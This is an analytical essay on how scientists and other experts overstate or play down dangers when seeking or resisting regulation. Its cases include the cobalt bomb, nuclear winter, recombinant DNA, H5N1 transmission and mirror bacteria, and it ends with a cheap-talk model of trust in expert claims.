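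A later paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that the trial's participants failed partly because the AI gave them bad advice. It re-examines the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for a DNA assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and then used them. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%.

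That figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, because the people who chose correctly despite bad advice were probably more capable than the rest. Still, it weakens the case that manual skill is a lasting barrier, since Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. Automation could further reduce the need for skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan experiments and operate the equipment, though people built, stocked and repaired it.

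The forecasters' first guesses were far too high. After seeing the 2025 result, they expected that only 7% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% by 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues think newer models could help considerably more than the old ones did, so the forecasters may have overcorrected.

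## Overstating a danger to win restraint

The virologists who overestimated what novices could do had little to gain from it, but an expert who wants a technology controlled has more reason to overstate its danger, because officials are more likely to act on a danger that sounds close and certain. The expert can do this without inventing anything, by describing the worst version of the technology and leaving out how unlikely or distant it seems to them. Critics now accuse some heads of AI companies of this, and earlier critics accused scientists who warned that nuclear weapons could wipe out humanity of the same thing.

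Describing a worst case is honest if the speaker says it is one, but listeners often forget the odds even when the speaker gives them.

### Szilard's cobalt bomb

Szilard, who had tried to keep fission research out of print in 1939, wanted the public to know more about nuclear weapons by 1950. On 26 February, less than four weeks after Truman announced the hydrogen bomb programme, he discussed it with Bethe and two other scientists on a University of Chicago radio programme, which was transcribed as *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950). Szilard had suggested the topic because, he said, Truman had not told people what hydrogen bombs meant and many newspaper statements about them were false.

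Bethe warned that ordinary hydrogen bombs would fill the air with radioactive carbon, and that enough of them might make life impossible. Szilard replied that this would take a very large number of bombs. He was worried about a bomb deliberately designed to spread radioactivity. Most elements become radioactive when they absorb neutrons, so a builder could add a suitable element to the bomb. Szilard assumed that the radioactive product would last about five years, drift around the world and settle as dust. He calculated that 50 tons of neutrons would be plenty to kill everybody on earth, which meant detonating about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen.

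He did not name an element, but cobalt fits his description. When it absorbs a neutron, it becomes cobalt-60, which loses half its radioactivity in a little over five years. Each atom of cobalt-60 weighs about 60 times as much as a neutron, so 50 tons of neutrons could make about 3,000 tons of it. Spread evenly over the Earth's surface, that comes to roughly six grams per square kilometre.

Szilard then asked who would want to kill everybody, and answered that a country might at least threaten to. A government losing a war could say it would set off its bombs unless the enemy stopped, and the enemy would hardly dare to call its bluff. Both superpowers could become "invincible" in this way. He wanted listeners to conclude that the bomb would not make them safer. He said that the country had "leaped before we thought", and that moving people out of the coastal cities would cost at least $15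 billion a year and would not protect anyone from this kind of radioactivity.

James Arnold, also at the University of Chicago, checked the idea. According to a newspaper report, *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report*, he thought it might be possible to build a bomb that came close to killing everyone, and that cobalt was the only practical element for it. He put the minimum cost at between $4 billion and $40 billion and the time at perhaps five or ten years. Even the higher figure was no more than Szilard expected the United States to spend on defence and dispersal in a single year. Arnold saw no "immediate danger" that anyone would build the bomb and, despite the headline, doubted that it would kill everyone.

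Arnold's check supports Szilard on the physics but not on how easy the weapon would be to build. Szilard had called it "very easy" to arrange a hydrogen bomb in this way and said that it would not take a very large number of them, but he was assuming that somebody already had hydrogen bombs. Bethe pointed out on the same programme that nobody could yet predict whether one could be made, but a listener might still have thought the doomsday version was close. Robert Bacher, a physicist who had recently left the Atomic Energy Commission, seems to have had such claims in mind when he complained in *The Hydrogen Bomb* (Engineering and Science Monthly, 1950) that some statements described real physical possibilities too improbable to deserve serious consideration yet. He wrote that scientists had frightened people "whether intentionally or otherwise". Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported that many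 scientists had stopped worrying about public indifference and started worrying about panic.

Szilard probably believed what he said. His calculation used only public information, so others could check it, as Arnold did. He corrected Bethe's claim about ordinary bombs even though it helped his case. When the chairman, Harrison Brown, asked whether winds could carry the radioactivity to one chosen country, Szilard said that nobody knew, though he called it a very serious possibility. The phrase "very easy" was careless, but nothing suggests that he privately thought the weapon impossible.

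The broadcast did not stop the hydrogen bomb. The cobalt bomb became famous through fiction such as *On the Beach* and *Dr. Strangelove*, and no country is known to have built one, but few governments would want a weapon that kills its owner, even without a warning. Weart credits scientists with helping to prevent nuclear war by making people fear it, but that judgement covers decades of warnings, and nobody can say how much this one contributed. Warnings can also reveal information to an adversary, a risk Bethe mentioned on the programme. He had opposed public discussion of the hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision because it showed the Soviets that Americans thought the bomb feasible.

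### The 1983 paper

Soot from burning cities absorbs sunlight, which warms the air around it and leaves the ground below dark and cold. If the soot rises above the weather into the stratosphere, it can stay there for years. On 23 December 1983, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan published *Nuclear winter* in Science. They had adapted models of volcanic eruptions to simulate several dozen nuclear wars. In many of the simulated wars of several thousand megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT), daylight fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures could reach −15 to −25°C. The five called these results "necessarily imprecise", but thought the most probable effects were serious.

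The results depended heavily on what burned and how much of it became smoke. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, set out the assumptions for readers of Foreign Affairs. They included these three cases:

| Imagined war | Warheads | Targets | Share of burned city-centre material that rises as smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 megatons (main case) | 10,400 | Mostly military, with 20% of the explosive power on cities and industry | 1.1% |
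| 3,000 megatons | 2,250 | Military only | No smoke, only dust |
| 100 megatons | 1,000 | The centres of 100 cities | 3.3% |

The most surprising result came from the 100-megaton war, which had 2% of the explosive power of the main case but caused cold and dark that were almost as severe. This was partly because every bomb hit a city, and partly because the researchers assumed that each ton of material burned in a city centre produced three times as much smoke.

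The model also had only one dimension, height. As Ossoff (2016) points out, it represented a planet covered entirely in land, with no oceans to keep the continents warm. It also had no winds to carry the smoke elsewhere. Sagan admitted in Foreign Affairs that air circulation might reduce the cooling by some 30%, but he left out this correction "to provide a small margin of safety". He also left out an effect that might have made the cold last longer.

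### Sagan goes public

Sagan publicized the nuclear winter findings before they appeared in the journal Science. Parade, a Sunday newspaper magazine, ran his article on 30 October 1983, and the next day he spoke to scientists and reporters in Washington. According to Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*, he began by noting that it was Halloween and wishing that his news were only a ghost story. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a hostile account, stresses that the publicity came before the first article in a scientific journal. Almost 100 scientists had discussed the findings at a conference in April, so the work had received some scrutiny, but outsiders could not yet check it.

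In *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) told Parade's readers that in the main case land temperatures fell to −25°C, except in narrow strips along the coast, and stayed below freezing for months. The −25°C figure was the cold end of the range published in *Science*, and he did not mention that the model had no coasts. He wrote of "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species", but conceded that the effects might be more modest than he and his colleagues had calculated.

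In Foreign Affairs, Sagan used the model to argue for a policy. He put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe at very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads, when the two superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads, and he called for cuts of more than 90%. He admitted that the threshold was uncertain and argued that a prudent government should assume a value below the bottom of his range. Sagan made clear that this was a rule for acting under uncertainty rather than an estimate of the threshold, but a reader who remembered only the number would have mistaken it for a finding.

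### Milder results and a failed forecast

In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, reported results from a three-dimensional model that included the oceans. They described a "nuclear fall", meaning autumn, which Ossoff says would be apocalyptic only in the absolute worst case. Sagan had been right that a better model would show less cooling, but the reduction was larger than the 30% he had mentioned. Schneider's work thus made a frightening warning less effective. He later caused a controversy by saying that scientists must balance being effective against being honest.

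In January 1991, as the Gulf War began, Sagan and Turco warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt the climate and harvests of southern Asia. Iraqi troops lit more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the Gulf region and cooled it by several degrees, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and the disruption in Asia did not occur. Sagan included the forecast among his own mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995). The error showed that he had been too ready to assume that smoke would rise, but it did not refute nuclear winter, because scattered oil wells do not burn like a city.

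Critics had already accused Sagan of putting politics before science. Russell Seitz's *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (1986) quoted Sagan's own rule that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than others. In a later letter to Nature, reprinted in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), Seitz quoted George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" he could remember. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer" and argued that too much was uncertain to know what would happen. Teller did not always demand so much certainty. The day before the Science paper appeared, he had told Keyworth that the X-ray laser was ready for engineering.

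Sagan's critics have a good case that he presented the work with too much certainty. He wrote in Foreign Affairs that there appeared to be "no significant disagreement in the conclusions", which was too strong for a one-dimensional model that other groups had only begun to test. But the evidence does not show that he expected a milder winter than he described. He published his assumptions, and he thanked both Rathjens and Teller for discussing the article or reviewing a draft. His Kuwait forecast also suggests that he was sincere, because someone who privately doubted the theory would have been unlikely to volunteer a prediction that could fail within months.

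Sagan mostly reported a bad case under real uncertainty, and he defended doing so. Scientists usually consider an estimate conservative if it claims little. In Parade, Sagan asked whether, with billions of lives at stake, it was more conservative to assume that the results would be worse than calculated. This is a reasonable way to set policy, but the public also needed to know how likely he thought the worst case was, and he gave no odds.

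### Effects on policy

Congress held hearings on nuclear winter and ordered the Defense Department to review the research. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) quotes the department's 1985 reply that the findings "only strengthen the basic imperative" of preventing nuclear war. The department was already trying to do that through deterrence and saw no reason to change. It also accused the Soviets of repeating American research back to the Americans and using it for propaganda.

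Ross writes that Mikhail Gorbachev took the prospect of nuclear winter far more seriously than the Reagan administration did. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models had been a great stimulus to act, but he was recalling events from more than a decade earlier, and he also had economic reasons to cut arsenals. Much of the interest in the subject then faded with the end of the Cold War. Scouras and colleagues also blame this loss of interest on the mixing of science and politics and on the lack of practical policies based on the findings.

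Sagan saw that his warning might also encourage new weapons. He predicted calls for small, accurate warheads that would burrow underground before exploding and so start fewer fires, and he called them the perfect weapon for a first strike. He also thought that a country with few warheads might build up to the threshold for climatic catastrophe so that it would be taken seriously. A government could find it useful to threaten such a catastrophe, just as it could with Szilard's doomsday bomb.

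### Newer models and what survives

Research revived in 2007, when scientists began to model a war between India and Pakistan. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2023) gives the projected cooling from 100 low-yield explosions as one to two degrees. That is far from −25°C, but Sagan had noted that a fall of one degree would nearly eliminate wheat growing in Canada. For a war between the United States and Russia, Ross cites a 2007 study that found cooling at least as large as in the coldest part of the last Ice Age. The cold also lasts longer in the newer models. Sagan had written mainly of months, but *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* reports that temperatures would be lowest two to three years after the war.

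A group at Los Alamos modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found negligible effects on the climate. Its dispute with researchers at Rutgers University is mostly about whether burning cities would form firestorms. A comment on *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* explains that the Rutgers researchers expect firestorms, whose rising air would carry soot into the stratosphere. The Los Alamos group thinks firestorms are highly unlikely and so expects very little soot to get that high.

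Ross argues that the two sides divide by employer. University and civilian government scientists tend to find severe cooling, while scientists at the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. The laboratories have an interest in the answer, but so did Sagan, who wanted disarmament, and neither interest is evidence about how high soot rises. The division may be less neat than Ross suggests. Scouras and colleagues list recent studies from both laboratories, but name only the one from Los Alamos as finding negligible effects.

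Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own. It found that many earlier studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than today's stockpiles could supply, and that some had assumed a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half was more likely. The largest war it proposed for future studies involves 2,000 warheads, the top of Sagan's threshold range. The committee was especially uncertain about what would burn, how much soot the fires would produce and how high the soot would rise. It accepted that intense fires can send smoke into the lower stratosphere, and it recommended that research groups run their models on the same cases and compare the results.

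Only a conditional version of the 1983 claim survives. According to Ross, the studies largely agree that if burning cities put enough soot into the upper atmosphere, the whole world would cool and people far from the fighting could starve, but they disagree about whether enough soot would get there. The prediction that 100 megatons could bring months of deep frost has not held up, and neither has Sagan's confidence that scientists agreed. The National Academies did not link their scenarios to particular outcomes, so they offered no threshold to replace Sagan's. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own assessment in 2027.

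## Playing down a danger to avoid regulation

Scientists who face regulation of their own work have a reason to play down its dangers, whereas Sagan, who wanted disarmament, had a reason to describe nuclear war at its worst. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists warned that a new way of combining genes might be dangerous, and by 1977 several of them were telling Congress that the danger was slight. In late 2011 a Dutch virologist called a flu virus from his laboratory one of the most dangerous anyone could make, and three months later he said that it spread poorly. In both cases the scientists changed their statements as new rules were approaching, but new evidence was also arriving at the time.

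### The alarm over recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning an early experiment of this kind with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack worried that the virus's genes would end up in bacteria that live in the human gut, and he later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

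In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. Cohen and Herbert Boyer had invented the most widely used method the year before. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume work under safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the American research, issued detailed guidelines in July 1976, and scientists who ignored them could lose their grants.

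Congress considered going further. In *Science, Biotechnology, and Recombinant DNA*, an oral history recorded in 1995, Cohen (2009) recalls proposals for severe fines and even prison. By 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Paul Rogers were each promoting a bill. The journalist Walter Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories* that some of the scientists who had first raised the alarm now believed the research could go ahead "in absolute safety" and were trying to head off the strictest provisions.

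The scientists had learned a good deal in three years. Laboratories had carried out more than 250 studies with the new methods without any sign of harm. Specialists in infectious disease had also joined the discussion, and they thought that K12, the weakened strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that most laboratories used, could not settle in a healthy person's intestines. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, notes that many molecular biologists had only rudimentary training in handling dangerous microbes. They could easily have feared things in 1974 that an epidemiologist would have dismissed.

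Some of them also had doubts before there was a bill to oppose. Cohen had wanted the 1974 letter to say explicitly that the dangers were conjectural. He, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the Asilomar statement. Cohen says he did so because the organisers had not yet written the final text. Berg changed his mind later, and he too came to oppose legislation. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*, he said in March 1977 that speaking out had been the right thing to do "in that time and place".

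The signers then tried to write a second letter saying that the risks now looked much smaller. By Cohen's account, they agreed that they should say something but disagreed about whether their original concerns had been valid. One draft called the early fears exaggerated and unwarranted, while another called them premature and probably unwarranted. Both drafts argued against the bills, but the signers never agreed on a text. If they had cared only about defeating the bills, they would probably have settled on some wording.

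### Cohen's experiment and the Falmouth letter

In 1977 Cohen and Shing Chang, a researcher in his laboratory, found that enzymes inside living bacteria could cut and rejoin DNA, much as scientists did in test tubes. Cohen had designed the experiment partly because he thought the result might ease public fears. In September he sent the unpublished paper to Fredrickson and to Larry Horowitz, an aide to Kennedy. Horowitz consulted several other scientists, who found it persuasive. Kennedy then withdrew his bill and cited new evidence from Cohen's laboratory.

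When reporters asked to see the evidence, Cohen told them to wait a couple of months for the journal to publish it, a decision he later called "pretty stupid". The delay meant critics could not examine a result that had already helped to stop a bill, much as senators in 1970 could not at first read the report on the Safeguard missile defence.

The result was real, but it was weak evidence of safety. The microbiologist Richard Novick reportedly objected that Cohen's conditions were so artificial that the event had essentially no chance of occurring in nature. Cohen doubts that Novick said this, and answers that he himself claimed only that the event could occur, and that any rare event takes a special test to detect. Even if Cohen was right, something that happens occasionally in nature may be more dangerous in a laboratory that grows billions of copies. Natural gene exchange could also be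 seen as a danger, because it might help new genes escape. In a letter that June, the National Institutes of Health (1977) told Lederberg that some of Kennedy's staff had taken another study of gene exchange as evidence of a serious "loophole" in the guidelines.

The scientists who opposed the bills also relied on a meeting of specialists in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Its chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, wrote to Fredrickson in July that the participants unanimously agreed that laboratory work with DNA could not turn K12 into an epidemic pathogen. Opponents circulated the letter widely, but the full proceedings did not appear until the following May.

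Susan Wright, a historian of science, argues in *Molecular Politics* that this was a selective account. The participants had agreed that K12 itself was unlikely to cause an epidemic. They had not agreed on whether its new genes could pass to hardier bacteria, and two of them wrote to Fredrickson to say so. An epidemic was also only one of the dangers people had raised in 1974, since a bacterium could make a laboratory worker ill without spreading further. Wright found that one participant at an earlier private meeting had advised concentrating on epidemics because that was what the public feared. A remark at the same meeting that this was molecular politics, not molecular biology, gave her book its title.

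The claim also became stronger as people repeated it. By October, one of the 1974 signers had written in a letter against the House bill that experts agreed almost unanimously that a bit of foreign DNA could not turn K12 into an infectious or pathogenic organism. Gorbach had said only that K12 could not become an epidemic organism. A congressman who read the letter would have thought that the experts had also ruled out harm to laboratory workers.

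The usual reply to Wright is that the risks proved small. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH's advisory committee for this research, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the work turned out not to pose unique dangers. He also thinks that the early caution was reasonable and delayed research by two or three years at most. The outcome supports the scientists' judgement of the risk, but it does not make the summary of the Falmouth meeting accurate. In the most direct test, NIH researchers exposed mice to bacteria carrying DNA from a tumour virus. The mostly reassuring results appeared in 1979, after the bills had died, so they could not justify what the scientists had said in 1977. The scientists who lobbied that year probably believed what they said about the risk, but some of them overstated how far the experts agreed.

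In his oral history, Cohen also describes two incidents that he did not disclose at the time. At a Senate hearing in 1975, Kennedy asked whether any genetic material was unaccounted for. Cohen had heard that someone had taken some from a colleague's refrigerator, but he remembers replying that he knew of no violation of the NIH guidelines. Those cannot have been his exact words, because the guidelines did not exist until the following year. Later, a junior researcher in his laboratory secretly tried to obtain bacteria that cause plant disease, for work that the guidelines allowed only under strict containment. Cohen made him leave and documented the incident, but did not tell the NIH because nobody had broken a rule.

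His answer to Kennedy was close to paltering, while in the researcher's case he only kept silent. Neither incident shows that the research was dangerous, but both would have helped legislators, who were deciding whether scientists could police themselves.

### The flu transmission experiments

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his group had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin, soon reported similar results. Both wanted to know how easily the virus could evolve naturally to start a pandemic.

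Science quotes a conference newspaper in which Fouchier called the finding "very bad news" and said the virus was "as efficiently transmitted as the seasonal virus". According to Scientific American's *What Really Happened in Malta This September*, he also told the audience it was "a very dangerous virus". In November he told Science it was probably one of the most dangerous viruses anyone could make.

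In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that people could misuse, unanimously recommended that journals leave out key details of both studies. *Dangerous Science* (Rozell 2020) notes that the board had never before recommended restricting a publication. In January leading flu laboratories agreed to pause such research.

Fouchier gave a much milder account at a panel discussion on 29 February 2012. CIDRAP News' *With new data, NSABB may revisit H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that he said the virus spread much less efficiently than the 2009 pandemic flu, and that "if anything" his data suggested that it spread poorly. Ferrets died when researchers put high doses into their lungs, but MDedge's *New details further blunt H5N1 flu danger* quotes him as saying that none of the seven infected through the air became severely ill.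 New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) quotes him as calling the idea that the virus would kill half the world's population "clearly, clearly wrong".

Fouchier did not clearly contradict himself about how deadly the virus was. ECDC's *Laboratory-created A(H5N1) viruses transmissible between ferrets* (2012) says that in September he reported infections that were "sometimes fatal", which was true at high doses. Many people assumed every infected ferret had died. Anthony Fauci, head of the NIH's infectious disease institute, said most experts at a closed World Health Organization meeting in February had thought so too.

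The two accounts of how well the virus spread conflict, because a virus cannot spread as efficiently as seasonal flu and also spread poorly. Fouchier's paper, which Science published in June 2012, agrees with the later account. None of the ferrets infected through the air died, and the virus spread less well than the 2009 strain. If he misstated how well it spread, he probably exaggerated it in September rather than understating it in February, when he was trying to get the paper published.

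A striking result brings a scientist attention, and Fouchier may also have wanted health officials to take the threat seriously. But by November the board was already reviewing his paper, and alarming descriptions of the virus could only hurt his chances of publishing it. This suggests he either believed the descriptions or had not considered how they would sound.

It is hard to tell how much of the February account was new. Fauci said it combined new data with old data that Fouchier had clarified. He could not say more because the participants in the World Health Organization meeting had agreed to confidentiality. Fouchier said he had not felt free to correct the press while the journal and the board were reviewing his paper. That explains why he said little in December, but not why he made the stronger claim about transmission in September.

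In February, Fouchier also made claims that went beyond his evidence. He said that H5N1 was "simply not" highly pathogenic in mammals, despite the many people it had killed. The true death rate is uncertain because doctors probably miss mild cases; Rozell gives estimates from 1 to 60 per cent. Fouchier also argued that most people would have some protection, because ferrets previously infected with seasonal flu did not become severely ill, but experiments on a few ferrets could not establish that for people. These claims are more plausible examples of playing down a danger than his new account of how the virus spread.

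The board met again in late March to consider revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's, and by 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's after further revision. Critics thought the board had given in to pressure from other scientists. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained to the NIH that the organisers had chosen an agenda and speakers that would produce this result. Yet the board had better information than in December, and the split vote suggests its members were judging the papers separately. Kawaoka had written in January that his virus killed none of the ferrets it infected.

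### The mirror bacteria warning

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, which some of them had been working towards. Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. All known life builds DNA from the right-handed form of its components and proteins from the left-handed form. Mirror bacteria would do the reverse. The scientists argued that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise these bacteria, which could then spread almost unchecked. Zimmer (2024) reports that the group published a 299-page technical report and called for a ban on research that could lead to such bacteria.

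*Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) estimates that scientists will probably need ten years or more to make such an organism, along with a great deal of money and several technical breakthroughs. Two of the scientists who wrote it later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. Anyone trying to frighten governments into a ban would have been tempted to choose an earlier date.

Some biologists thought the distant date was a reason not to act. Andrew Ellington, of the University of Texas at Austin, compared a ban to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. Others doubted a mirror bacterium could find enough to eat, since most food would have the wrong handedness. The group answered that some nutrients have no handedness, and that someone could engineer the bacteria to use others. Chemists who make mirror-image molecules for possible drugs worried that new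 limits would also catch their work, although the group had said it should continue.

The warning gained support in 2025. That February, participants in a meeting at Asilomar to mark the 1975 conference's fiftieth anniversary called on scientists not to create mirror life. In June researchers met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris to discuss which kinds of work to restrict, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how far short of a living mirror cell researchers should stop.

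Some of the people who issued the warning gave up more than others. Kate Adamala, of the University of Minnesota, gave up her own work towards a mirror cell. Many of the others worked in different fields and were proposing to give up something that did not yet exist. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* states that the institute and its staff received no funding for the research. Money is therefore a less likely motive for them, though a warning can also bring recognition.

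### When to trust a claim against interest

A claim against the speaker's interest is good evidence of what the speaker believes, because few people would make it without believing it. Suppose a biologist will lose her grant if Congress passes a bill. To use invented numbers, she will call her work safe 95 times in 100 if she believes it is safe, and 60 times in 100 if she believes it is dangerous. She will call it dangerous 25 times in 100 if she believes it is dangerous, and once in 100 if she believes it is safe. A listener who starts with even odds should be only about 61% confident that she means it when she calls the work safe, but about 96% confident when she calls it dangerous. The difference comes from her interest in avoiding the bill.

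A sincere expert can still be wrong, especially when the danger lies partly outside her field, as epidemics did for many molecular biologists. Berg and the other signers surely meant their 1974 warning, which threatened their own research, but most of what they feared did not happen.

A listener can also misjudge the speaker's interest. When Cohen told Rogers that his bill was unnecessary, Rogers asked why the American Society for Microbiology supported it. Microbiologists seemed to be asking for limits on themselves, which is usually a good reason to believe a danger is real. By Cohen's account, the society's president expected Congress to pass some law and preferred a mild one. Cohen was describing an opponent's motives, but others made similar calculations. After the city of Cambridge tried to stop the research, Harvard wanted a federal law that would override local ones. The Harvard Crimson's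 *Playing to Win* quotes a congressional aide who called the House bill "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form".

People who warn of a danger can also earn admiration, which makes up for some of what they lose by speaking. Cohen complained that some people at Asilomar seemed to be "pinning a medal on themselves" for taking responsibility. A warning also does less harm to speakers who have little left to lose, or whose competitors would be hurt more by the restriction.

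A claim that serves the speaker's interest can still be true. But when a biologist in 1977 or an AI company today argues against regulation, their word alone is weak evidence, so they should let other people check their claims. Cohen was largely right about recombinant DNA, and he would have been more convincing if he had shown the reporters his paper.

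## What suspected misstatement does to belief and trust

When nobody can check a claim before a decision is due, the listener has to judge how much to believe someone with a stake in the answer. In a simple economic model of this problem, suspicion hurts honest experts as well as dishonest ones. Psychologists and political scientists have run experiments on how people respond when experts admit uncertainty, report bad news or argue for a policy.

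### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and the receiver cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an expert can convey through cheap talk to a listener who knows that their interests differ.

Suppose an engineer knows how feasible a device is on a scale from 0 (hopeless) to 1 (certain to work). The defence ministry does not know, and it considers every value equally likely before she speaks. It wants to act on the true value, for example by granting her that share of the budget she requested. She wants it to act as if the value were higher by an amount b, and the ministry knows this. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the ministry's action and the action that side wanted.

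Let b be 0.1, and suppose an engineer knows that the true value is 0.5. If the ministry believed any number she gave, she would say 0.6. The ministry would expect this and subtract 0.1, so she would say 0.7, and the ministry would have to subtract more. The ministry therefore cannot rely on any exact number she gives.

The ministry can rely on two vague messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and act on the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. The engineer now has no reason to lie. If the true value is 0.2, she would like the ministry to act on 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she says "below 0.3". If the true value is 0.5, she would like 0.6, so she says "above 0.3". The dividing line falls at 0.3 because at that value she would like 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so either message suits her equally well.

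The larger the bias, the less she can convey:

| Bias (b) | What the engineer can convey | What the ministry acts on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact value | The exact value |
| 0.05 | Below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 |
| 0.1 | Below 0.3 or above 0.3 | 0.15 or 0.65 |
| 0.25 or more | Nothing | 0.5, whatever she says |

With two messages, the dividing line between them is at 0.5 minus twice the bias. At a bias of 0.25, the line is at zero, so every engineer would send the higher message and the ministry would learn nothing from it.

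The engineer with a bias of 0.1 never deceives the ministry, but the ministry still misses much of what she knows. Its average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if she said nothing and zero if it knew the exact value. Her own average loss is 0.041, about four times what it would be if she could commit to reporting the exact value every time. An expert who wants to influence policy may therefore gain more from a reputation for accuracy than from the freedom to exaggerate.

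The ministry can also wrongly suspect an unbiased engineer. Suppose it thinks her bias is 0.1. If the true value she is reporting on is 0.35, the honest message is "above 0.3", which leads the ministry to act on 0.65 and overshoot by 0.3. If she says "below 0.3", it acts on 0.15 and undershoots by only 0.2. So if she only wants the ministry to act on a number as close as possible to the truth, she should send the false message.

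Suspicion can also become permanent. Lecture slides from Columbia University state that each such game has a maximum number of useful messages, and that the two sides can also settle on any smaller number. With a bias of 0.1, they can settle on two messages or on one, and a single message conveys nothing. If the ministry ignores whatever the engineer says, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, which makes the ministry right to ignore them.

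### Checks, reputations, rivals and credulous listeners

An engineer with test results can offer evidence instead of cheap talk. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the economist Navin Kartik contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold evidence but cannot lie. If the ministry knows that the engineer can prove the true value, it should take her silence to mean that the value is as low as possible. She will then show her results whether they prove 0.9 or only 0.2, because the ministry would otherwise assume something lower.

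This reasoning fails if she has an acceptable excuse for silence. In 1970, for example, the Pentagon could keep the Safeguard report confidential without appearing to admit that it contained bad news. The reasoning also fails if the ministry does not know whether she has run any tests.

Kartik's own model covers the cases in between, in which people can lie but face some penalty for it, such as a fine or a bad conscience. In these cases experts routinely inflate their claims, and listeners who know this discount the claims. Listeners will probably also discount a newcomer's estimate in such a field, even if she hasn't inflated it.

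An engineer who advises a ministry repeatedly has a reason not to exaggerate, because a ministry that catches her this year can ignore her next year. This works well for weather forecasts, which can be checked the next day, but badly when an engineer says a weapon is twenty years away, since she may have retired by then. An engineer with a good reputation also has the most to gain from lying when the stakes are highest. After being right about ten small projects, she could use that record to oversell an eleventh that costs a hundred times as much.

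Rival experts help if they know the same facts and want different things. If one engineer would only ever inflate her estimate and another would only ever lower his, the truth lies between their estimates, and the ministry can be fairly sure of it when they agree. But rivals cannot supply knowledge that neither has, and in 1949 neither Teller nor Oppenheimer's committee knew whether the Super would work. Rivals' views also have to reach the listener, and Woodruff's letters about the X-ray laser did not.

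Credulous listeners make lying worthwhile again. If some ministers take every number at face value, an engineer who knows that the value is 0.5 can say 0.6 and get exactly what she wants from them. Wary ministers learn little from the same claim, so one statement can mislead part of an audience while the rest hardly react. Specialists' reactions to a briefing are therefore a poor guide to how a magazine's readers will take the same words.

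### Admitting uncertainty

The ministry in the model knows the engineer's bias and adjusts for it exactly, whereas real listeners have to guess at the bias. Many experts also fear that people will mistake admitted uncertainty for incompetence.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 participants. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence explaining that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how far they trusted the number and the people who had produced it.

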